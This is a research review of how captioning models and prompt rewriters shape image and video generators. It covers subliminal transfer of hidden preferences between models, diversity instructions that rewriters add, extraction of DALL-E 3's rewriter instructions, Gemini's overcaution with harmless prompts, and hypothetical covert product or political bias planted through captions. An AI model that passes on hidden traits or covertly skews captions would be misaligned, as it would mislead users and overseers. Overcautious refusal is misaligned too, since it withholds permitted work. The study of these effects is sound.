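Captions resemble paraphrases more than number sequences, because a captioner has to express given content in its own words. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. When the animal was the dolphin, fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano trained on the remaining paraphrases named it 19.1 points more often than copies trained on neutral paraphrases. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically clear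 for owls. Paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points.

These results make it plausible that accurate captions could carry a hidden preference to another copy of the captioner. They don't show that the preference would reach a different kind of network.

### Numbers and captions in vision-language models

In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) tested whether the effect also occurs in models that process images. They trained one teacher on 2,000 pairs of animal photographs to choose a target animal, such as a panda, every time. A control teacher received the same pairs and questions, but the target was the training answer only half the time.

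The researchers then gave both teachers pictures of one to eight coloured shapes. Each teacher had to count the shapes and write eight numbers from a range that depended on the count. The researchers kept only the pictures for which both teachers gave valid answers, and trained one student on each teacher's numbers. Both students started from the same base model and trained on the same 8,000 pictures, so only the numbers differed.

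In the test, the students chose among photographs of six animals. The largest gap across 48 combinations of animal, model and number-sampling method was 9.92 points, so it overstates the typical effect. It occurred with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the control student chose the panda 30.50% of the time and the other student chose it 40.42% of the time. When the teachers sampled their numbers at random instead of always taking the most likely one, the panda gap fell to 1.58 points. Preferences for facial features such as beards or headwear passed more weakly. In the smallest model, the gaps ranged from 1.33 to 3.50 points, and some could have been due to chance.

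The students also picked up some of the teacher's wording. Hatami and colleagues asked the models to explain their choices, removed the animal names and compared the words. On a scale from 0 to 100 for content words shared with the teacher, the panda student scored 8.14 and the control student 4.92. When all three models had chosen the same picture, the scores were 14.45 and 8.82. The overlap was small, but the students had trained only on numbers. A captioner trained on a related model's output could therefore acquire some of that model's phrasing even if the output contained no descriptions.

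*Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to recaptioning by using captions as the training material. The researchers first gave vision-language models a preference for owls and had them choose among eight nearly identical versions of each photograph, while the human-written captions stayed fixed. New students trained on the chosen versions shifted towards owls. These students captioned about 8,000 other images, and the researchers removed every image for which a caption named one of the eight animals in the test. They then trained new students on the remaining captions.

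With Qwen3-VL-8B, this last set of students picked owls from a list of eight animals 37.2% of the time, compared with 30.2% for students trained on control captions. The result held when the researchers repeated the last training step with new random settings. With LLaVA-1.5, the effect met their criterion once but not in a repeat, and with Qwen2.5-VL it never met it. The filter allowed words such as "bird", so some captions may have contained ordinary clues.

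The image-selection results are also relevant to pipelines like Motif's, where the captioner's tags help select the footage. However, the shift was modest, since the first students did not consistently name owls more often when asked for an animal without a list. Kim and colleagues also tried to pass preferences between four pairs of different models through image selection, but none of the attempts met their criterion.

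### A number-trained text encoder in Qwen-Image

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hidden preference in a language model could affect generated pictures. The image generator Qwen-Image 2.1 uses the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B as its text encoder. The researchers instructed one copy of Qwen3-VL-8B to love cats, had it write 100,000 number sequences, and trained a second copy on those sequences. They then used the second copy as Qwen-Image's text encoder and left the rest of the generator unchanged.

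| Student's trait | Prompt | Change in pictures showing the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | "My favorite cute creature." | +8.9 points |
| Owl | "A creature of the night." | +7.9 points |
| Leopard | "A spotted animal." | +9.4 points |
| Colours | Nine prompts, such as "A rose." | +0.6 points |
| Art styles | 16 scenes, such as "A garden." | +0.8 points |

Across 15 prompts, the average increase for cats was 5.3 points. The effect was specific to the animal, because neither cat students nor lion students produced more of the other group's animal.

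Colours and styles barely changed, even though the students' internal representations of images had shifted towards them. Amjith and colleagues traced the difference to how Qwen-Image uses a prompt. Training on numbers added nearly the same small vector to every word. Which animal appears depends on the whole prompt, so a shift spread across all the words can change it. The colour of a dress depends mainly on the word "dress", and the shift at that word was too small to change it. If a similar process affected captions, it might change which animals appear without giving the pictures the captioner's preferred lighting or style.

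The researchers also trained students on numbers from a teacher instructed to hate cats, and these students produced more cats too. The increase was 7.8 points on prompts about a loved animal and 15.1 points on prompts about a hated one, compared with 16.5 and 25.2 points for students of the cat-loving teacher. Both kinds of student drew more cats on the "hated" prompts, so the pictures reflected the topic of cats rather than the teacher's attitude towards them.

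The teacher's attitude did show up in the student's weights and, in some cases, in its text. When Amjith and colleagues searched for the English word that best matched the changes in a student's weights, the top result was "disgusting" for all 19 students whose teachers hated the trait, and for none of the students whose teachers loved it. In text, students of a teacher that hated crimson named it as their favourite colour 3% of the time, compared with 65% for students of a teacher that loved it. Students of cat-hating and cat-loving teachers both named cats as an animal they loved about 40% of the time. An attitude can therefore pass to a student without showing in the pictures, at least for the simple traits in this study, which did not include social biases.

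### Whether ordinary recaptioning meets the conditions

In the text experiments, the student learned to write what the teacher had written. An image generator instead receives captions as input and learns to predict the noise in a picture, so its training target comes from the footage. The derivation above relies on the student imitating the teacher's output, so it does not apply to a generator trained on captioned footage.

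A generator can acquire a hidden preference by training on another generator's pictures. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment run by an AI research system. The system trained a copy of Qwen-Image to draw bananas when a prompt mentioned only "fruit", had this teacher make more fruit pictures and discarded those showing bananas. A second copy, trained on 164 of the remaining pictures, drew a banana 25.6% of the time when asked for its favourite fruit, compared with 2.1% for a control trained on an ordinary copy's pictures. The text encoder stayed frozen, so the change occurred in the part that makes the pictures. The filter checked only the main fruit, so bananas in the background could have remained. The result is a reason to be cautious about training on pictures from a related generator, but captions played no part in the experiment.

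| Experiment | What the student learned to produce | Shared base |
|---|---|---|
| Gisler and colleagues | Paraphrases | Yes |
| Hatami and colleagues | Numbers | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues, final step | Captions | Yes |
| Amjith and colleagues | Numbers | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Pictures made by the teacher | Yes |
| Ordinary recaptioning | Pictures from the footage | Usually no |

The text encoder is the part of a generator most likely to share a base model with the captioner, as in NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano. Fine-tuning Qwen-Image 2.1 on captions from Qwen3-VL-8B would create the same overlap. But a shared base model alone doesn't pass on hidden preferences. Developers usually freeze the encoder, so it can't learn from the captions.

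Some researchers train the encoder together with the generator, as Chatterjee and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion 2.1, but that encoder is a CLIP-type model, not a copy of a captioner. Even a copy would be trained to reduce the error in the predicted noise, not to imitate the captioner's text.

A hidden preference can also skew the wording of the captions, and this route doesn't require the captioner and generator to share a base model. In Amjith and colleagues' tests, student models trained on numbers named their preferred animal or colour earlier than other students as an ambiguous picture gradually became clearer. A captioner that preferred cats would probably use the word "cat" a little more readily, and any generator could learn from the changed captions.

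The generator might learn the opposite of the captioner's preference. If a captioner names cats more readily than dogs, fewer of the images whose captions don't name the animal will show cats, as in the earlier example of blurred backgrounds. A generator trained on those captions would then show cats less often when a prompt doesn't specify the animal, whereas the preference in the encoder experiment led to more cats.

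### A possible route through the encoder

None of these experiments trained a generator on a captioner's text, but two of them suggest how a hidden preference could get from captions into pictures. Kim and colleagues used captions to pass a hidden preference to a fresh copy of Qwen3-VL-8B, and Amjith and colleagues showed that a hidden preference in the same model can change the images Qwen-Image produces. A developer could connect the two steps by training a vision-language model to imitate a related captioner's captions, then using it as a generator's text encoder. Amjith and colleagues note that text encoders are increasingly trained on other models' output.

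Whether a preference would survive both steps is conjecture. Captions shifted Qwen3-VL-8B's answers to a multiple-choice question by about seven points, and the effect was unreliable in the other models. In both experiments, researchers had deliberately created the preferences. A captioner's natural tendencies may be weaker, or too diffuse to pass in the same way.

Researchers could test whether a hidden preference passes from captioner to generator by having two captioners, only one of which has the preference, describe the same pictures, and then removing every caption that hints at it. They would train a copy of Qwen3-VL-8B on each set of captions, use each copy as the encoder for the same generator, and compare the pictures produced from plain prompts. They could also train two generators directly on the two sets of captions, using an unrelated, frozen encoder. If those two generators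 differed by more than chance and the captions' wording could explain, the argument that recaptioning lacks the conditions for subliminal learning would be wrong.

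## Prompt rewriters: the captioner's style at the moment of use

A generator receives the captioner's text only during training. In use, it receives text from a user, who may type only "a lake at dawn". A generator trained on dense captions has rarely been trained on text that short. Its pictures may be bland and repetitive, as Brack and colleagues found, or may not follow the prompt at all. Betker and colleagues expected this problem with DALL-E 3 and concluded that it should receive only highly descriptive prompts. Few people write such prompts, so many services use a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands a user's short prompt before it reaches the generator.

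### GPT-4 as DALL-E 3's rewriter

Betker and colleagues published the instructions they gave GPT-4 for turning short prompts into "extremely detailed and descriptive" ones of 15 to 80 words. The instructions include worked examples. In one, "a man holding a sword" becomes a description of a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest, holding a blade that glows blue.

The paper also shows pictures made with and without rewriting. One prompt is "A bird scaring a scarecrow." GPT-4's version describes a large, vibrant bird with an "impressive wingspan" swooping towards a scarecrow that "appears to tremble" in a sunlit field. Some of this detail helps the generator by making clear which of the two is frightened, but "impressive" adds a judgment the user didn't ask for. In another pair, the rewrite adds a "serene lake" to a prompt about a small boat, using the same adjective the captioner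 used for the bathroom.

OpenAI measured the benefit with Drawbench, a set of prompts that expose common failures. It used a version of GPT-4 that can process images to check whether the pictures matched the original prompts.

| Generator | Short prompts | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% |
| DALL-E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% |

DALL-E 3 gained far more than the other two, as one would expect if training on dense captions makes a generator depend on dense prompts. But Stable Diffusion XL's CLIP encoders may have cut off the longest prompts. GPT-4 also solved part of the task. For example, it corrected the boat prompt, which was misspelled almost beyond recognition, before DALL-E 3 generated an image.

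OpenAI uses GPT in the same way for Sora, but its technical report gives no instructions or scores for this step. Google's video generator Veo 2 has a rewriter that is on by default. According to Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*, the rewriter can add camera movements and sound effects to a prompt.

### CAPE-T2V: matching prompts and captions

A general language model can write long prompts, but they won't necessarily resemble the captioner's text. *CAPE-T2V*, published in August 2026 by researchers at Fudan University and the developer of the video generator Kling, tries to make the two more alike. Its captions and rewritten prompts share a format with six fields: a short summary, a dense description, the main object, the background, the camera and the style. Two models using the same format may still choose different details, arrange them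 differently and use different phrases.

The first step was to train the rewriter. A large model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, served as the captioner and wrote target captions in the six fields. The researchers paired these targets with three kinds of input: brief captions, detailed captions, and imitation user prompts that the large model derived from the targets. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on about 735,000 pairs to produce the target from the input, so it learned to write in the captioner's style from both short and long inputs.

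The second step fine-tunes two open generators, Wan2.2 and LTX-2.3, on 54,000 clips, each five to ten seconds long. The large model described each clip, and the trained rewriter put the description into the six fields. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of each generator on the same clips and descriptions, but had the large model fill in the six fields by following a written instruction. In the tests, the trained rewriter expanded the prompts for both copies, so the copies differed only in which model had written the final training captions.

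To measure the gap between training captions and rewritten prompts, the researchers converted each text into a vector and calculated

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

x and x′ are two different captions, and y and y′ are two different rewritten prompts. The function k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|² / 2σ²) is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. σ sets how quickly k falls. If captions and prompts follow the same distribution, the terms cancel and the result is close to 0.

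The gap was 0.0758 for the comparison captions and 0.0673 for the trained rewriter's captions, a reduction of 11%. Comparing only texts of equal length gave almost the same reduction. Most of the gap remained, possibly because the test prompts describe scenes that real footage lacks, such as a moonbeam that solidifies into a ladder.

The table gives the videos' scores in per cent. StoryEval counts how many of the events in a prompt occur in the video, and VBench-2.0 covers areas such as physics, common sense and control.

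| Rewriter | Generator | Wan2.2, StoryEval | Wan2.2, VBench-2.0 | LTX-2.3, StoryEval | LTX-2.3, VBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 45.9 | 55.01 | 29.1 | 52.88 |
| Developer's own | Original | 47.5 | 55.78 | 53.7 | 60.74 |
| Trained | Original | 64.6 | 60.87 | 53.1 | 60.50 |
| Trained | Fine-tuned on comparison captions | 67.6 | 61.73 | 54.0 | 60.63 |
| Trained | Fine-tuned on rewriter's captions | 69.2 | 62.85 | 55.4 | 61.55 |

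Rewriting prompts had a much larger effect than matching the captions to them. A good rewriter raised the StoryEval score by 19 points for Wan2.2 and about 25 for LTX-2.3, while matching added 1.6 and 1.4 points. In one published example, the prompt describes a CD tray opening, receiving a disc and closing. The matched generator showed these steps most clearly, while the comparison version made a disc appear without placing it properly.

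Matching also improved scores on a third test, of how well videos combine objects, attributes and actions, so it did better in all six comparisons. But the comparisons come from only two pairs of training runs, and small differences could be due to chance in training. The researchers also note that they have not shown that the smaller gap caused the higher scores.

In the published captions, a stock sentence passed from the large captioning model to the trained rewriter, and from there into the generator's training text. All three of the large model's sample captions end with "The visual presentation stays focused on the described subjects and actions." The rewriter ended its caption for a clip of street football with the same sentence, in place of a useful fact that the comparison caption had included, "Realistic live-action footage."

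### A second route for framings and norms

Let r(c|u) be the probability that the rewriter turns the user's prompt u into the longer prompt c. The pictures that users see then follow

p(x|u) = Σ r(c|u) p(x|c)

where the sum runs over all possible rewritten prompts. The captioner influences p(x|c), which describes how the generator interprets a prompt, and the rewriter determines which prompts it receives.

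The two influences can reinforce each other. If a generator has learned from its captions to associate "serene" with pale, expensive rooms, and a rewriter expands "a bathroom" to "a serene bathroom", users will get such a room without having typed "serene".

A rewriter trained on captions can also learn which details to add. In one of the training pairs for *CAPE-T2V*, the input mentions a person pouring food into a pot, and the target adds a pink bowl and chopped vegetables from a fuller caption. If captions of firefighters usually said "man", a rewriter trained on them would probably add "man" to most prompts for a firefighter. The videos would then mostly show men, even if the generator alone would show men and women about equally often. *CAPE-T2V* did not test for this.

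*Aligned but Stereotypical?* tested eight image generators on prompts about occupations, which ranged from a bare job title to a long description written by a language model. Its bias score runs from 0, when all groups appear equally often, to 1, when the imbalance is greatest. Both bias and prompt following rose as the prompts became more complex. However, each generator made ten pictures from the same long description. A service that writes a new description for every request could show a wider range of people.

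### Instructions to vary the people shown

Companies have also used this stage to change who appears in pictures. With DALL-E 2, OpenAI introduced a technique for prompts such as "firefighter" that don't specify race or gender. In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that people in pictures from an early trial tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI responded by tuning ChatGPT's instructions so that rewritten prompts described more diverse people. The new instructions raised a combined score, useful only for comparison, from 60.8 to 64.0. A second round of rewriting by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI launched without this step, partly because of the delay it would add.

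Users later extracted instructions of this kind from the product. *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes a rule to state each person's descent and gender, and not to make everyone in a given occupation the same gender or race. The Decoder judged the instructions genuine because the text was the same across different accounts.

Such additions can have side effects, because the generator's associations with a single added word can affect the rest of the picture. In one of OpenAI's examples, adding "Japanese" to the description of an elderly man in a park changed the blurred background as well as the man. In another, calling a guitarist Asian influenced the appearance of the violinist beside him, while calling him African did not. Rewriting also put people where they didn't belong, as when it added a middle-aged Filipino man and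 a young white woman to the "potato citizens" in a prompt about tiny potato kings.

Google had a more public failure in February 2024, three weeks after it added image generation to its Gemini app. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that the app apparently refused to show white people. Google paused the app's generation of images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for cases that clearly should not show one, and the model had become too cautious about harmless prompts. Raghavan did not specify whether the tuning had changed a rewriter or the image model itself, so the incident is good evidence that a company's deliberate choices can change who appears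 in pictures, but not that a rewriter was responsible.

How well such instructions work depends on the language model. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) used 14 prompts for jobs that image generators associate with one gender, with four pictures per result. The original prompts gave 12 results that showed only men or only women. After rewriting, the less common gender was missing from seven results with Llama, two with Mistral, one with ChatGPT and none with Claude. ChatGPT and Claude more often specified visible features, while Llama often failed to turn a sound analysis of the bias into a good prompt. None of the models predicted that "an emotional person" would produce mostly women, so they varied emotion, age or ethnicity more than gender.

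A general instruction to be fair can increase bias. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, a fixed fairness instruction in the system prompt of Qwen-Image's text encoder raised the bias score from 0.859 to 0.880. Having the encoder's language model write a new instruction for each prompt lowered the score to 0.804.

### What tests of a public service measure

Anyone who types a prompt into a public service and counts the people in the pictures is testing the rewriter and the generator together. The table uses the earlier example of executives, on the assumption that the generator always follows a stated gender.

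| Rewritten prompts | Generator's default without a gendered word | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never mention gender | 80% men | 80% men |
| 80% say "man", 20% say "woman" | 50% men | 80% men |
| 50% say "man", 50% say "woman" | 80% men | 50% men |

The first two services look identical from the outside, but only the first has a skewed generator. In the third service, the rewriter hides the generator's skew, which would reappear if someone turned the rewriter off.

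Prompt rewriting affects comparisons between products. In *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2024), a classifier found 123 women in 1,016 pictures from DALL-E 3 and 12 in the same number from Stable Diffusion XL. It labelled 314 of the people from DALL-E 3 as Asian, and one from Stable Diffusion XL. The study ranks DALL-E 3 as the least biased of three models. But OpenAI had tuned DALL-E 3's rewriter to vary gender and race, so the difference may be weak evidence about the two generators or their training captions. The same problem applies to the associations that Sun and colleagues measured in Sora.

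Some services let testers separate the two parts. Microsoft's Azure platform rewrites all DALL-E 3 prompts by default but includes the rewritten prompt in the response, so a tester can count how often the rewriter added a gender. Google lets developers turn off the rewriter for Veo 2. For its image generator Imagen, Google returns the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words, according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*.

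With the rewriter turned off, the results may reflect the generator's trouble with short prompts more than what it learned about people. A better test of the captioner's influence would bypass the rewriter and give the generator long prompts in the captioner's style. These prompts would describe the clothes, the room and the light, but not the person's gender.

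## Writing captions to shape a generator on purpose

A developer can change what a generator shows by changing the captioner's instructions, which alters the text of every training pair but leaves the clips as they are. Other ways are to choose different footage, tune the finished model or instruct the prompt rewriter. The captioner's instructions can set what captions must mention, how long they are, which terms they use, which inferences they leave out and whether they rate what they describe. Researchers have tested required content and length most thoroughly in trained generators. There is much less evidence on loaded terms and forbidden inferences.

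### Required content and length

For *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), Chen, Deng and colleagues at ByteDance trained 15 versions of a generator from the same starting point, with the same images and amount of computing, changing only the captions. Three sets of captions expressed the same facts in prose of increasing length. The other 12 put the information into named fields.

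Longer prose left the training error essentially unchanged, but adding fields lowered it and raised scores on GenEval2, a test of how well pictures combine the things a prompt asks for.

| Fields in the captions | Average length in tokens | GenEval2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base fields | 447 | 46.79 |
| Plus the position of each object | 542 | 48.65 |
| Plus scene context | 647 | 49.72 |
| Plus changing attributes, such as actions | 803 | 52.94 |
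| Plus depth and relationships | 1,062 | 55.16 |
| Plus photographic details of each object | 1,374 | 57.70 |

Part of the gain may come from the test prompts. Gemini 3 Pro expanded each user prompt into the full set of fields, and the researchers then removed the fields that a version had not seen in training, so versions with richer training captions also received richer prompts. The researchers also trained each version only once.

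To measure how informative a caption is, Chen and colleagues checked how much easier it becomes to predict once a vision-language model sees the picture:

G = Σ [log P(t_j | earlier tokens, picture) − log P(t_j | earlier tokens)]

The sum covers the tokens t_j that carry content. Across the 15 sets of captions, the training error fell almost linearly as the average G rose (r = −0.984). Bayes' rule makes this plausible, because with exact probabilities and every token counted, G would be the logarithm of p(x|c)/p(x), the factor by which a caption raises the probability of its own picture.

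A judgement can raise G just as a fact can. If seeing a room makes "elegant" much easier to predict, that word adds to the score as "lamp" does. A developer who picks captions by G would therefore have no reason to remove framing. The ByteDance format even includes fields for a picture's overall intent and atmosphere, so the captioner has to interpret every image.

These runs show that requiring captions to include certain content can improve a generator's control over objects, positions and actions. None of the runs required captions to state a socially important fact and then counted how often it appeared in outputs for plain prompts. The closest test is the moving-letters experiment, in which default sizes and colours drifted when captions never mentioned them.

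Caption length mainly affects which prompts a generator can handle. Lai, Saveris and colleagues at Apple trained generators based on Stable Diffusion 3 with short captions of about 10 to 15 tokens, longer captions of 40 to 60, and alt text (*Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models*, 2025). The table gives scores on GenEval's short prompts.

| Training captions | Average | Two objects | Counting |
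|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text | 62.3 | 80.4 | 58.3 |
| Short | 66.1 | 80.1 | 68.9 |
| Longer | 59.1 | 60.2 | 67.7 |
| Longer, mixed with alt text | 67.4 | 84.2 | 68.9 |

The longer captions alone gave the lowest average, largely because the generator trained on them often failed on prompts with two objects. Mixing in alt text removed this weakness, much as random caption lengths helped in the experiments by Brack and colleagues. A shorter caption forces the captioner to leave more out, and the instructions can determine what it leaves out first. Length therefore matters for steering, even though it doesn't by itself favour any product, party or moral view.

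### Terms and forbidden inferences

Captions can teach a generator a special vocabulary. *Waver* (2025) trains a video generator on captions that each begin with a description of the visual style. In its published examples, the same prompt about a couple walking through a city produces six kinds of animation or realistic video, depending on the opening phrase.

An ambiguous term in captions can make a generator confuse two meanings. *Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes an anime image generator trained on Danbooru, a public collection of images tagged by its users. The tag "doctor" referred to both a profession and a particular character, and an early version handled prompts for a male doctor poorly. The researchers report that cleaning up the tags and adding generated images with captions solved the problem, but they show examples rather than counts.

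Park and colleagues also object to hiding the names of artists whose work is in the training data. As with the wheelchairs that captions never mentioned, leaving out a name does not remove the artist's style from the output, but users lose the name they would need to request or avoid that style.

A fixed list of categories also limits what captions can name. The captioning instructions for the image generator *LLaDA-Image* (2026) suggest 20 labels plus "other". The labels include fashion, beauty, parenting and packaging, but none covers news, politics or conflict.

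These examples show that terms can control style and that ambiguous terms can cause confusion, but not what happens when a captioner replaces a neutral word with a loaded one, such as "protest" with "riot". To find out, researchers would have to train two generators on the same clips and captions, with only that word changed.

Captioning instructions often forbid inference, but evidence of how this affects generators is lacking. *LLaDA-Image* asks for an "objective, information-dense" description, and Motif's prompt forbids comments on atmosphere. In *Advancing Video-Text Pretraining with Multi-View Captions*, Thoker, Vandeghen and colleagues (2026) told a vision-language model to correct machine-written video captions without inferring speech, emotions or intentions. On all six tests, the corrected captions improved a model that finds videos from text descriptions, by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage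 points. But that model does not generate videos, and the correction also removed invented actions and on-screen text, so the ban on inference may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

Such a rule can also have effects it does not specify. In one of Thoker and colleagues' examples, the draft caption describes a woman on a rocky shore, and the corrected caption calls her "a person". The instruction contains nothing about gender. A single example can't show how often this happens, but if it happened more often for women than for men, the rule would shift the generator's default for "a person" towards women.

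### Labels that grade the picture

The best quantitative evidence on evaluative labels comes from *LACON* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained an image generator on 110 million images, each with five automatically calculated scores: aesthetic appeal, probability of a watermark, sharpness, amount of visual information and brightness. The generator received the scores as extra tokens, separate from the captions. When generating images, the researchers set the scores to desirable values.

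For comparison, the researchers trained other copies with the same computing budget, either on all the images without labels or only on images that passed a filter.

| Training images | GenEval | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Best 5%, no labels | 58.3 | 14.0 |
| Best 65%, no labels | 68.0 | 13.1 |
| All, no labels | 67.0 | 13.5 |
| All, no labels, with a negative prompt | 67.1 | 13.5 |
| All, with labels | 70.9 | 12.0 |
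| All, with labels and guidance for each label | 71.6 | 11.2 |

The labelled version did better than every filtered one, which is good evidence that a generator can learn from poor pictures without producing them by default. The negative prompt in the fourth row is a list of unwanted features, such as "ugly" and "watermark". It replaces the empty marker in guidance, so each step moves away from those features. The negative prompt barely helped without labels, possibly because ordinary captions rarely said which pictures were ugly or had watermarks, so the generator had little chance to learn what those words meant.

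The result does not prove that the same labels would work as words inside a caption. Several developers have put such labels in captions, but with less evidence that this works. *Waver* appends a phrase about video quality to each caption and puts unwanted qualities, such as low definition, into the negative prompt. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) appends a motion score, and its published example shows more movement as the score rises.

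In *Aquarius*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2025) added video quality scores, face scores and camera movement labels to the captions used to train ByteDance's video generators for marketing. The generators followed the quality scores and camera labels to some extent early in training, but less so later. A label may therefore lose its effect by the end of training, although Shi and colleagues give no figures.

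Quality labels also reflect someone's taste. In *Illustrious*, the tags run from "worst quality" to "masterpiece", which covers roughly the top 8% of pictures by score. Adding "masterpiece" to a prompt steers the generator toward whatever tends to score highly. If pictures of women scored higher than pictures of men, adding the word would also make the generator produce more pictures of women.

### A fight in the playground

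Captions can also make it possible to avoid content in generated videos without removing it from the training footage. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 playground clips in a training set contain a fight. Every caption says "children in a playground", and the captioner adds "fight" to the captions of some or all of the clips that show one. The table gives the results for a perfect generator without guidance.

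| Treatment of the 100 fight clips | "Children in a playground" shows a fight | Adding "fight" shows one |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned | 10% | Depends on the text encoder |
| Mentioned in half, at random | 5.3% | 100% |
| Mentioned in 90%, at random | 1.1% | 100% |
| Always mentioned | 0% | 100% |
| Removed from training | 0% | Depends on the text encoder |

Labelling fights consistently in captions stops a plain prompt from producing one by accident, but it also lets anyone who wants a fight get one every time by adding a single word. Removing the clips that show fights makes them harder to request, but it also removes everything else in those clips. Liang and colleagues attribute their filtered generator's weaker pictures of rare subjects, such as morpho butterflies, to this kind of loss.

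Park and colleagues applied the labelling approach to provocative pictures. Training on tags usually involves dropping some at random, so a provocative picture sometimes appears with only harmless tags. Their generator then occasionally produced provocative pictures, consistent with the middle rows of the table. They therefore kept the relevant tags in every caption. They report that leaving those tags out of a prompt, or using guidance to steer away from them, effectively prevented such pictures. They give no rates, so it is unclear how close a real generator came to 0%.

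### From a label to conduct

Now suppose the captioner calls each of the 100 fights "cruel". The generator learns to associate the word with those clips. If the captioner used the word only for fights in which several children attack one, the generator would associate it with those fights. In both cases, the generator shows less cruelty when given the plain prompt, but it still produces a cruel fight every time the prompt is "a cruel fight", so the reduction does not indicate disapproval.

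The label does not make the generator averse to cruelty, because training rewards only accurate prediction of the noise. The error is calculated the same way whether the picture shows a beating or a game of tag. A clear label can even make the generator better at depicting cruelty on request. Similarly, in the encoder experiment by Amjith and colleagues, a teacher's dislike of cats did not reduce the number of cats in the pictures.

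Turning the label into conduct takes another component that treats some labels as better than others:

- A prompt rewriter could remove "cruel" or replace the fight with a game. The rewriting rules for the image generator *Lens* (2026) include an instruction not to "beautify, age-shift, sexualize, stereotype" people beyond what the user requested.
- A negative prompt could contain "cruel" by default, in the way *Waver* uses "low definition".
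- A filter could have a vision-language model label each finished video and block those it calls cruel. Motif's tags for unsuitable content work on the training footage instead.
- An agent could read the labels and revise the request. Chen and colleagues have a model judge each picture and rewrite the fields responsible for any failures. Their loop looks for mistakes in the picture, but its operator could add a rule about cruelty.

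In each case, the generator learns a distinction from the label, and the other component applies a rule based on it. People who run an open generator themselves can leave that component out. Further tuning with a reward model that gives cruel videos low scores would be harder to undo, because it changes the generator itself. Even the prompt "a cruel fight" might then produce milder scenes.

The choice of rewriter can make a large difference. Chen and colleagues kept the generator and caption format fixed and replaced the rewriter, a small language model, with a much larger one from the same family. The score on GenEval++, another test of prompt following, rose from 46.4% to 86.8%. The test did not concern values, but the result shows how much a system's output can depend on a component that is never exposed to the training captions.

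### What experiments on language models can and cannot show

Language models offer more direct evidence that labels in training text can affect a model's behavior. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues (2023) marked pieces of training text as good or bad according to an automatic score. They trained models on both kinds, then had the models generate text after the "good" marker. This method, called conditional training, reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten.

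*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined tags for harmful text with filtering, rewritten versions of harmful material and examples of refusals. The share of attacks on the model that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. This drop reflects all four methods together, so we can't tell from it how much the tags contributed.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's language model Claude on texts that explain or illustrate values. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

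Moral explanations in captions probably would not give an image or video generator values, because the generator only receives the text as input. It would learn which pictures usually accompany such explanations. A language model, by contrast, learns to produce its training text. If that text explains why cruelty is wrong, the model learns to write such explanations and may use similar reasoning when choosing how to answer a request.

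Conditional training is the closest match because, as with the labels in *LACON*, the model learns from good and bad examples, and someone has to choose the "good" setting when using it. The results of Kutasov and colleagues are a weaker guide, because they concern a model that can give advice, explain itself and refuse. The comparison may be closer for a system that both writes text and makes pictures, if it learns to write the captions as well as draw from them.

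### Commercial and political uses

The developer of a generator can directly change the captions it is trained on. The maker of a widely used captioner, or anyone who publishes a popular set of machine captions, could influence many generators at once. An advertiser or a government could try to influence any of these parties through payment, regulation or pressure.

Some commercial preferences already shape ordinary practice. Shi and colleagues, whose generators serve marketing, filter clips with a model that scores people's attractiveness, among other things. This changes the footage rather than the captions, but it shows how a business purpose can determine who appears in the training data.

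Captions could support hidden product placement. Suppose 1,000 clips show a can of cola, 300 of them from a sponsor and 700 from its rivals. The captioner names the rival brand in 90% of the rivals' clips and never names the sponsor. That leaves 300 sponsor clips and 70 rival clips captioned only as "a can of cola". Given that phrase as a prompt, a generator that reproduced its training data perfectly would show the sponsor's can 81% of the time, compared with 30% in the footage. If the captioner instead named the sponsor in all of the sponsor's clips, the generator would never show the sponsor's can for that prompt.

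Captions could bias a generator politically through the choice between two defensible words. Suppose two parties each hold 500 marches, and 100 of each party's turn violent. The captioner writes "riot" for the second party's violent marches and "protest" for all the others. The prompt "a riot" would then always show the second party's supporters, although both parties were violent equally often. All the violent marches captioned "protest" would be the first party's, which the rule's author might not want.

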